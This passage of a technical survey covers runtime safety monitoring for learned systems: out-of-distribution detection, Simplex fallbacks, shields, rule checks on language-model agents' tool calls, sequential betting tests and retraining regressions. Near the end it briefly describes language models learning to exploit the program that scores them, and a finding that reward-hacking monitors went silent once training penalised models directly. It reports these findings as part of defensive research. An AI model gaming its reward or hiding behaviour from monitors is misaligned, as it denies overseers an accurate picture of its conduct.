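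A detector that relies on a single score can also miss some changes in its inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, inputs can change without changing the distribution of the score. For example, shuffling an image's pixels does not change its average brightness. A detector that measures only average brightness and has a false alarm rate of 5% would therefore also flag 5% of the shuffled images, which is no better than choosing at random.

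*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves another limit, this one for detectors that adjust to new data without labels. Suppose that 10% of familiar inputs look odd, and that 50 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and look exactly like the odd ones. The detector then receives 145 odd-looking inputs, of which 50 are unfamiliar and 95 are familiar. It would receive the same 145 if all the inputs were familiar and conditions had merely changed a little. To keep false alarms at 10% in that harmless case, it can flag only 100 of them. Because it cannot distinguish the unfamiliar inputs from the odd-looking familiar ones, it catches on average at most 100/145, or 69%, of the unfamiliar inputs.

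### How many alarms are right

The earlier example with 20 violations in 10,000 runs assumed a false alarm rate of 1%. At the 5% that is common in OOD detection, even fewer alarms are right. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are good, and it flags 5% of them, which is 4,995.

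Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. With a camera that takes ten images per second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds. If it caught only 40% of bad inputs, which is the most the ImageNet results suggest it would catch, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm still raises the probability that an input is bad from 0.1% to 1.9%. That helps in choosing which recordings people should review, but a car cannot brake at every alarm. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% with no loss of detection. If errors on successive images were independent, requiring an alarm on two images in a row would reduce the false alarm rate to 0.25%, and about 27% of alarms would be right. Successive images are usually very similar, so the real gain is smaller.

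The false alarm rate in use may also be higher than intended. Balachandran used training data to set detectors to a 10% false alarm rate, but measured 19.4% on new data of a familiar kind. In the example above, a similar increase would cut the share of alarms that are correct to about 1%.

Some detectors adapt during use by storing inputs that look unfamiliar and comparing later inputs with them. If a batch contains nothing unfamiliar, the detector stores the oddest familiar inputs. Similar familiar inputs then look suspicious, so it stores more of them. When 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and arrived in bursts, typically over 90% of the stored inputs were familiar, and detection worsened in all 96 combinations of data and model that Balachandran tested. Comparing inputs with a fixed set of older data when deciding what to store breaks this loop. With that change, the share of wrongly stored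 inputs never exceeded about 11% in the main experiments.

### What teams monitor in practice

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed research papers and grey literature, such as company blogs, white papers and tool manuals. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, where they stopped after the top 200 results. The searches gave 9,147 results, which they reduced to 322 by removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts. Following citations added 109 more. After reading the texts, they kept 136 sources, 100 formal and 36 grey.

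The review provides indirect evidence about deployed systems, because it covers what people publish and what vendors offer and does not survey teams. It also leaves out large language models, personal blogs, and papers that only present a new method for detecting drift or unfamiliar inputs.

The sources most often describe monitoring a model's performance, data drift (a gradual change across many inputs) and anomalies (rare, unusual inputs). Data drift made up 26% of the monitored aspects in the grey literature and 18% in the formal literature. The two literatures differ more in their reasons for monitoring. Declining performance accounted for 28% of the reasons in grey sources and 13% in formal ones, while safety violations accounted for 8% and 17%. Naveed and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the many academic studies of machines such as cars and robots.

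To measure accuracy in practice, a team needs labels (the right answers), which may arrive late or never. About half of the formal sources and 36% of the grey ones describe monitoring that needs no labels, and another 42% of the grey sources describe monitoring that needs some. Without labels, teams can track the model's confidence, compare its predictions with those of a second model, or test whether the inputs have changed. They also track response time and memory use, which can be measured without judging correctness.

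There is little published evidence of how well any of this works in service. Only 18 of the 136 sources report an evaluation in an industrial setting, and one of those is from the grey literature. Another 32 propose a method or tool without evaluating it.

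## Acting on an alarm: fallback controllers and blocked actions

When a monitor raises an alarm in a moving car, the system has to respond within a fraction of a second. One option is to hand control to a fallback, such as a program that brakes in a straight line. Engineers need to work out the last moment at which this handover can still prevent an accident.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture has three parts. A capable controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe, normally runs the system. A simpler controller, which engineers have proved safe, is the fallback. A switch checks each command from the capable controller and decides which controller is in charge. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the switch also returns control to the capable controller once the system is safe and stable.

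Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish allowed states from safe ones. An allowed state breaks no rule at the moment. A safe state is one from which the fallback can keep the system in allowed states from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state, because it has not hit anything, but it is not in a safe one. A switch that waited for a rule to be broken would always act too late, so it runs this check at every decision:

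1. Predict the system's state at the next decision if the capable controller's command goes through.
2. If that state is safe, let the command through.
3. If not, use the fallback now.

With this check, a system that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. A command that passes the check leads to another safe state, and when a command fails the check, the current state is still safe, so the fallback can take over. This argument does not depend on how the capable controller works, so engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

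*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a cruder check that does not depend on the particular command. The check shrinks the set of safe states by the most the state could change in one time step, and the system switches to the fallback controller when its state leaves this smaller set.

### A car braking before an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and can then slow it by 8 m/s every second. The switch makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

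A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 400/16 = 25 metres here. The car covers another 4 metres before the brakes respond, so its state is safe if the gap is at least 29 metres. Letting it drive on until the next decision uses up 2 more metres. The switch can therefore allow a steady speed only if

gap ≥ v × (0.1 + 0.2) + v²/(2a) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres.

If the gap is 31.5 metres, a command to hold the speed passes, but a command to accelerate at 3 m/s² fails because the car would then need 31.8 metres to stop. If the car holds its speed, the gap at the next decision is 29.5 metres. The switch then brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

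On ice, the brakes might manage only 2 m/s². The same switch would brake at 29.5 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s. Stopping in time would require a gap of 106 metres. But a switch that always allowed for ice would brake 75 metres too early on a dry road, so the capable controller would rarely be in control near obstacles.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this run-time computation by calculating safe states in advance for many ranges of conditions. While the system runs, the switch uses the safe states that match the current conditions, and it can choose among several fallbacks. The paper reports that the switch kept a real robot safe as it followed a path under a controller trained to imitate examples. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average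 and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

Calculating all the safe states of a complex system in advance may be infeasible. The switch can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the predicted state at every decision. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback itself then needs no proof, because the simulation checks that each manoeuvre ends in a known safe state. If a later manoeuvre fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. The simulation has the same role as the proof checker described earlier, but its result is only as good as its model of the machine.

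### Shields

A shield leaves the learned agent in control but blocks any action after which it might become impossible to keep a rule. Engineers work out in advance which actions these are. Suppose a robot's battery must never run out away from its charger. Each step uses one unit of charge, and the robot can either wait or move one metre. The calculation runs backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every state in which the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger.
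2. Mark every state from which all actions lead to a marked state. For example, a robot with one unit left, two metres from the charger, cannot get back.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

The marked states are those where the battery has fewer units left than the robot has metres to go. Suppose the robot has four units and is three metres from the charger. Moving away would leave it with three units at four metres, so the shield blocks this move, even though the battery would last another three steps. The robot can still wait for one step, but then it has to head back. If people or other robots can affect what happens next, the shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever they do.

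For commands that vary continuously, such as acceleration, a safety filter can output the safe command closest to the controller's original command. In the car example, it would reduce the acceleration instead of braking hard. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory where outside users can run their own code on the robots. A filter prevents collisions, so the staff do not have to verify each program first. However, Jäger and colleagues note that a filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and for some machines nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time.

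Simplex switches, shields and filters depend on the same three assumptions. The model of the system must be correct, and in the example of the car on ice it was wrong. The sensors must also be correct, and an earlier example showed that a poorly trained object detector can make a proved shield fail. Finally, a safe action must always exist, which is not the case for a robot that starts at three metres with two units of charge.

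### Rules for agents that are still learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If it learns on a real machine, its errors can do damage. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the right size is hard to choose. Suppose a shortcut gives a delivery robot 10 extra points and causes a collision once in 200 trips. With a penalty of 1,000 points, collisions reduce the reward by an average of 5 points per trip, less than the 10 points gained, so the robot learns to take the shortcut. A shield would block the shortcut regardless of the reward.

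Blocking an action can also reduce the reward. Suppose a parcel is five metres from the charger and the battery holds eight units. The shield stops the robot from fetching the parcel because it assumes the robot uses one unit per metre, so the round trip would take ten. If that assumption is right, the robot loses a delivery but avoids being stranded. If the robot uses only half a unit per metre, it could have made the trip, and the shield blocked the delivery unnecessarily.

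Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018), in *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, propose combining the two methods. A monitor blocks actions that would probably break a rule and lowers the agent's reward for choosing them, so the agent learns to stop proposing them. The three warn that a thorough monitor may be too slow. For example, a traffic light may turn red while the monitor checks whether a car can cross the junction within two seconds. They present a design but no experiment, and Hobbs and colleagues call the best way to use shields during training an open question. The case for using shields in training therefore rests more on reasoning about the method than on measured gains.

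### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best evidence that automatic handover works in service comes from aircraft with human pilots. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the capable controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

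In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. One pilot had said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would consider unnecessary, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

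The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities result from flying into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The 98% is an estimate of what is possible, not a result calculated from the actual saves. The saves also occurred in conditions that suit a fallback and that a car among pedestrians lacks: the ground does not move, maps show where it is, and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere.

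### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software, for example to send an email, run a program or transfer money. Before a call takes effect, ordinary code can check it against explicit rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Any transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, make it perform a different action, or have a language model reconsider the plan.

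Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules:

| Agent | Result with AgentSpec | Result with rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| runs program code | prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | identified 87% of risky code |
| controls a robot that handles objects | eliminated all hazardous actions | 96% of alarms correct, 71% of hazards caught |
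| drives a car | obeyed the law in all tested scenarios | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The checks added only milliseconds. Most of these figures count only the unsafe actions that the rules stopped, so a rule that blocked everything would score 100%. The share of alarms that are correct is a better measure of wrongly blocked tasks, but as with other monitors, it falls when hazards are rare. If 96% of the alarms from o1's rules were correct on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless actions, roughly four out of five blocks would be mistakes in use where one action in 100 is hazardous.

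Some harms are hard to express as rules. The rule about Bob checks only who receives the money, so it would permit a transfer of $10,000 to a family member when the user meant $100. A second rule could limit the amount, but no rule can cover every way a transfer could differ from what the user wanted. Harm can also build up over several steps that are each permitted, or come from the meaning of a text, as with bad medical advice in a polite email. To catch such cases, a rule needs a condition that only a learned judge can evaluate, and the judge may make the same errors as the agent.

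An agent's fallback is often simpler than a car's, because an agent that has not yet sent a payment can just stop. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems, with neither usable.

### Does a good fallback make assurance of the learned part unnecessary?

The proof behind Simplex does not depend on the learned controller, so if the fallback always works, nobody needs to test or verify the learned controller to guarantee that the system obeys the stated safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless write that such designs are no substitute for some confidence in the main controller, and there are several reasons to agree.

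Some systems have no safe stop. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, although it can circle while its fuel lasts. A car can stop, but Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that wrongful emergency braking can cause severe harm. Suppose a lorry follows the car at the same 20 m/s and can decelerate at only 5 m/s². The lorry needs 40 metres to stop and the car needs 25, so the lorry hits the car if it is less than 15 metres behind, even if the lorry driver reacts at once. Handing control to the car's driver does not solve the problem either, because people react too slowly.

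The switch and the controller may also fail together. In May 2023, an F-16 partially lost electrical power about 11 seconds after taking off into cloud in South Korea. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the power loss corrupted data on the aircraft's attitude (its angle to the horizon). The pilot's main display kept showing a false horizon with no warning. Auto GCAS also failed because it needed data from the same navigation unit. The pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet, and the aircraft was destroyed. Auto GCAS's designers had reason to make it shut down when its data fail, because with a false horizon it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

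A self-driving car has the same weakness if its switch relies on the pedestrian detector to find obstacles. When the detector misses someone, the fallback does not brake either, so the detector needs its own assurance, however good the fallback is. Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that other parts do not act on bad data, but this helps only if the component detects the failure. A second sensor gives better protection if it fails for different reasons. Software can be a shared weakness too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design does not protect against a crash of the operating system that runs both the fallback and the switch.

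Frequent switching is also a hazard. If the switch returns control as soon as the car is safe, the learned controller may accelerate at once and trigger the brakes again, repeating the cycle several times a second. This wears out the brakes and makes the car hard for other drivers to predict. Auto GCAS avoids the problem by keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands to avoid sudden changes. But Jäger and colleagues warn that blended commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command steers the car straight into it.

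Even without these problems, the learned controller's reliability matters if the fallback sometimes fails. Suppose the fallback succeeds in 98% of emergencies. If the controller needs the fallback once every 100 hours, the system has an accident every 5,000 hours on average, compared with every five million hours if the controller needs it once every 100,000 hours. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. To reach that level with this fallback, the controller could need it no more than once in 20 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 60 million hours of operation in which the controller never needed the fallback.

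## Detecting that earlier evidence no longer holds

Engineers use test results, proofs and calibration runs to approve a system. A later change can make this evidence out of date, even if it was sound at the time.

### What can change after approval

Four things can change, and each undermines different evidence:

| What changes | Example | Test results | Proofs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
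| the environment | more snow | no longer match real use | those about the network alone still hold; those about how the car moves may not | error margins may be too small |
| the component's parameters | nightly retraining | describe the old network | describe the old network | describes the old network's errors |
| the rest of the system | a new camera, worn brakes | may no longer apply | hold only if the other parts still meet their contracts | error margins may be too small |
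| the requirement | more room for cyclists | old verdicts refer to the old rule | prove the old rule | may need recalculating |

Some evidence remains valid after a change. The Simplex proof, for example, still holds after engineers retrain the capable controller. When a requirement changes, engineers can check old recordings against the new rule, as long as the recordings include the quantities needed to evaluate it.

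People usually change parameters and requirements on purpose, so a version record shows which evidence is out of date. But no such record covers changes in the weather or in the condition of the brakes, so a monitor has to infer them from data. Even a guarantee that holds under a bounded shift requires such a monitor, to detect when the shift exceeds the bound.

Some changes do not show in the inputs. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and right answers changes. A bank's fraud model encounters data drift if customers start to shop at night, and concept drift if thieves learn to imitate customers' normal purchases, because purchases that look the same as before may now be fraudulent. Bugs in the software that prepares the data can also look like a change in the world.

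### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a team wants to know whether a detector has become less accurate since approval. An ordinary significance test calculates how likely results at least as bad as those observed would be if accuracy had not changed, and raises an alarm if that probability is below 5%. A single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy has not changed. But a monitor repeats the test as data arrive, and random variation can cause a false alarm at each repetition, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows.

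Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The risk grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments, because each test reuses the earlier data, but it eventually approaches 100%. A monitor that runs ten times a second completes 1,000 tests in under two minutes.

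Pocock's remedy is to set a stricter limit for each test. With ten tests, a limit of 1.06% keeps the overall risk at 5%. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial with five analyses, the limit was 1.58%. The last analysis gave a p-value below 5% but above 1.58%, so Pocock judged the apparent advantage of one drug combination inconclusive. The team must fix the number of tests in advance. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses a similar approach for decisions already in use, dividing α, the accepted probability of a false alarm, among a fixed number of reviews. That works for quarterly reviews, but not for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

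### Testing by betting

A sequential test keeps its false alarm rate no matter how often someone checks the result. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether the model behind a proof still fits the real system.

The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each observation, it assigns a factor to every possible outcome, then multiplies its wealth by the factor for the outcome that occurs. The factors must be fair, meaning they average at most 1 if the model is right. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

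If the model is right, the monitor's wealth cannot grow on average, so its average when the monitor stops is at most 1. If the wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would push the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the run lasts. This is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call such a wealth record an e-process.

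In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a robot moves left or right along a row of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Multiplying the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because the average factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the true probability to 0.95, the average factor becomes 1.065, and the wealth typically passes 20 after about 67 moves to the right.

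The same wind lowers the success rate of moves to the left to 0.55. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed, as the model predicts, so a monitor that ignored direction would miss the mismatch. A monitor that kept separate statistics for every cell and direction could find it, but only after many visits to each cell. Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that pools evidence from situations with similar features, using features chosen by engineers. In experiments on 925 monitoring problems, it detected mismatches faster than earlier monitors.

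*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary tests with a sequential test on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the data after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. The false positive rate was far above 5% for the ordinary tests and below 5% for the sequential test.

### Monitoring a barrier certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply the betting method to another kind of safety evidence. A barrier certificate gives every state a score with three properties:

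- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- While the system is safe, the score does not rise on average from one step to the next.

If the system starts with a score of 0.04, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 4%. This is because the score, like the monitor's wealth, does not rise on average and so is unlikely to grow 25-fold.

In one of their examples, the state is a number x, and the system is safe while x is between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − x² and by a random number whose square averages 1. The score is x², so its average after one step is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x² in the safe range. If x is 0.2, the score falls on average from 0.04 to about 0.037.

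For more complex systems, a neural network can learn the score from data. The third property may then fail in states that the data did not cover, or it may hold in a simulator and fail in use. The monitor tests this property as the system runs:

1. Choose a bet λ, using only what has happened so far. It must be at least 0 and at most 1 divided by the current score.
2. Observe the next state and calculate the rise in the score, which is negative if the score falls.
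3. Multiply the evidence, which starts at 1, by 1 + λ × (rise in score).
4. Raise an alarm if the product reaches 1/α.

Suppose the score rises from 0.020 to 0.022 and λ is 50. The factor is 1 + 50 × 0.002 = 1.1. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If every factor is 1.1, the product first passes the threshold at step 32, when it is about 21. If the factors alternate between 1.1 and 0.9, each pair multiplies the product by 0.99, so it never reaches the threshold.

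The choice of λ affects how much the monitor detects. If the monitor always makes the largest permitted bet, the product equals the current score divided by the starting score. A run that starts at 0.1 would then trigger an alarm only at a score of 2, twice the level that marks unsafe states. Cao and colleagues instead adjust λ based on recent steps. Their monitor stops betting while the score is trending downward, so a long fall does not erase the evidence already accumulated.

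If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm during an episode (one run of limited length) is at most α. The monitor needs no model of how the system moves. The limit applies to each episode separately, so 100 episodes with α = 5% could produce five false alarms on average. Dividing α by 100 would keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 episodes to 5%, but it would raise the alarm threshold to 2,000. With a factor of 1.1 at every step, the product would not reach that threshold until step 80.

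The guarantee does not limit missed alarms or the delay before an alarm. An alarm shows only that the score has risen more than it normally would under a valid certificate, and does not predict harm.

In experiments on small simulated systems with valid certificates and α = 5%, the default monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.1% of runs from any starting state. When Cao and colleagues disturbed one system so that its certificate became invalid, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe. In another system, whose learned certificate was invalid from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping runs at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so in about half of the dangerous runs the alarm came too late or not at all. The evidence in that system took about 300 steps to reach the alarm threshold, and episodes of 100 steps produced no alarms.

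The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, one of which was opening a drawer. The researchers introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. An alarm locked the arm's brakes.

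| Result in 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| completed the task | 12 | 10 |

Barrier evaluation and monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1% of the time between commands. In some of the runs that the monitor failed to stop, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

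For this test, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to get faster alarms. With the lowered threshold, 19 faulty runs left the workspace, compared with 40 with a constant threshold. But lowering it weakens the guarantee, raising the limit on the false alarm rate to about 27% for α = 10%. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, but by the 3/n rule, that only shows the false alarm rate is below about 10%.

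*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a verifier checks the certificate over all states the system could reach in the next few steps. The verifier can find a flaw before the system reaches the affected states, but it needs a description of how the system can move.

### Monitoring the learning process

If a component keeps learning in service, its parameters change without anyone deciding on each change. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes monitors for the learning process. In its example, an agent learns where to send a police patrol car. Each night has six one-hour shifts and the city has three risk areas, which gives 18 combinations of hour and location. The agent's reward is between 0 and 3, depending on how serious a crime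 the patrol finds.

The monitor estimates from the recorded shifts how the environment responds to each action. It then answers three questions:

- **Has the agent seen enough?** The monitor calculates how far a lack of data could distort the estimated long-term reward of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The verdict is "unverified" until the agent has tried every action in every state, and then "violated" until the possible errors fall below chosen limits.
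- **How close is the policy to the best one?** If the current policy is worth between 4 and 5 points and the best between 5 and 8, the current one achieves at least 4/8 = 50% of the best result, and perhaps all of it.
- **How long will it take to evaluate a policy after a change?** The change may be a new policy, a new reward or a new environment.

For the third question, suppose criminals change their habits, which changes the rewards. With the agent's settings, each full round of updates changes its estimates by at most 62.5% as much as the previous round. The first change is at most 6 points, so the changes fall below 0.05 points after a little over ten rounds. Each hour comes up once every six shifts, so a full round takes six shifts. The monitor therefore predicted that the agent would need 62 shifts, or about ten nights, but it needed about 30 shifts.

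The prediction is rough because it assumes that ten visits to each state are as good as ten full rounds of updates. After a change in the environment, the monitor can give only a very cautious worst case until it has observed the new conditions. The method also needs a finite list of states and actions, which rules out many robots.

A simpler check is whether the reward has stopped changing. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a moving average for this. Because an agent can settle on a poor policy, it also measures whether the agent completes its task, and hides this measurement from the agent during training. A rising reward can also mislead if a language model has learned to exploit the program that scores it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a test that alters the model's outputs to see whether the score depends on their meaning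 or only on their formatting.

Faults in the training software can also go unnoticed. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the usual error curve looked normal while the weights on different processors drifted apart. Engineers took ten days to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and fix it, according to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that applies specification mining to training. It infers rules that a training run should obey and checks them during the run. According to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025), TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while existing methods caught two.

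### When the right answers arrive late

The barrier monitor can calculate its score at every step, but a monitor of a model's accuracy needs labels. Suppose a bank counts a loan as sound only after 12 months, and its model becomes less accurate in January. The bank will make a year's worth of loans before it has complete results for the first of them.

Checking only the inputs avoids the wait for ground truth, but it raises alarms about benign shifts. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such shifts should not trigger a costly response.

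Even a few labels that arrive promptly can help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with labels from a second model. Suppose a detector's error rate on 10,000 new images is 6% by the second model's labels. People also label 500 other images from the same period, and on these the detector's error rate is 8% by the people's labels but 5% by the second model's. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by three points, and the corrected estimate is 9%.

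The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, although the estimate is then less precise. Methods that use no true labels have to assume that the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is hard to check.

The monitor raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. This average can hide a recent rise in error. Suppose the error rate stays at its original 2% for 90 days and then jumps to 12%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. Even with perfect measurements, the average would take another 90 days to reach the 7% threshold.

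Google Flu Trends was a deployed model that used search terms to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. Its decline became visible when official figures arrived. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the official figure. The researchers suggested that Google's changes to its search service, which was part of the system outside the model, had contributed.

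A simple betting test could have detected the problem early. Suppose a monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.5 after each estimate that is too high and by 0.5 after each one that is not. This bet is fair if both outcomes are equally likely every week. Whatever the order of the other eight weeks, the wealth would have passed 20 within the first 30 weeks. However, a model that is right on average but errs in the same direction for weeks at a time could also push the wealth past 20.

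### When interventions change the data

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the argument that an effective model should change the world, so a shift in the data can be a sign of success. But the shift also makes the model's accuracy harder to measure.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate without treatment. A model flags 80 of them and 80 others, so it catches 80% of the cases and half of its alarms are right. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 cases. In the records, 40 patients deteriorated, and the model had flagged 20 of them. The model now appears to catch half of the cases, with one alarm in eight correct. Better treatment would make it look even worse, and a new model trained on these records might learn that the flagged patients were at low risk.

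An intervention can also stop a run before it has recorded the data that engineers need for repairs. Cao and colleagues used recorded runs of the robot arm to correct its commands. When they tested the correction on one task with two of the faults, only 1 of 20 runs succeeded, because the lowered bar had stopped the recorded runs after 23 to 38 steps. With the constant bar, the recordings were longer and 16 of 20 runs succeeded.

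If a monitor's verdict feeds into training, the monitor may stop working. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that monitors still detected bad responses after training that used their verdicts to adjust the reward, but raised no alarms after training that penalised the model directly through its loss function.

In medicine, Pocock similarly warned that showing doctors a trial's interim results can change how they act afterwards. Pocock recommended keeping some results secret, but a safety monitor's alarms must reach the people or programs that have to respond.

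A team can instead leave a small random sample of cases without the intervention. A bank could approve a random 1% of the loans its model would refuse and see how many borrowers repay. Withholding treatment or disabling a car's brakes would be too dangerous, so engineers have to estimate what would have happened, for example by replaying the case in a simulator.

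## Approving a system again after it has changed

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that warns nurses when a patient may deteriorate, and retrains it every month on new records. Each retraining makes the old tests, proofs and calibration out of date. Repeating all that work could take longer than a month, so engineers try to reuse part of it. Regulators have to decide which updates need a new approval.

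### Updates that break what used to work

In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests after every change to check that what used to work still works. With ordinary software, one newly failing test usually blocks a release. A retrained model rarely passes every test the old model passed, because training adjusts all the weights together and so changes answers that nobody meant to change.

A higher average score can hide new errors. Suppose the old model is right about 9,000 of 10,000 test patients and wrong about 1,000. The new model corrects 500 of those errors but is wrong about 300 patients whom the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, even though results get worse for 3% of patients. Researchers call these 300 cases negative flips.

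Negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, can do more harm than old errors because people have learned when to rely on the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make a model more accurate and still worsen the decisions of the people who use it. They proposed penalising new errors during training, which reduces accuracy somewhat but also leads to fewer errors that users don't expect.

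A team needs more than a minimum average score. It can keep a list of cases that every version must get right, limit the share of negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) elsewhere, and apply both checks separately to important groups of patients. It should also compare each version with the one that regulators originally approved. If each update is compared only with the previous version and may score half a point lower, twelve updates can all pass and still lose six points in total.

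### Reusing an old proof

Proofs about the old network also stop applying after an update, but some of the work behind them can sometimes be reused. For example, the network described earlier outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property to prove is that the output is at most 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The old proof split the range at zero and showed that the maximum is 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5.

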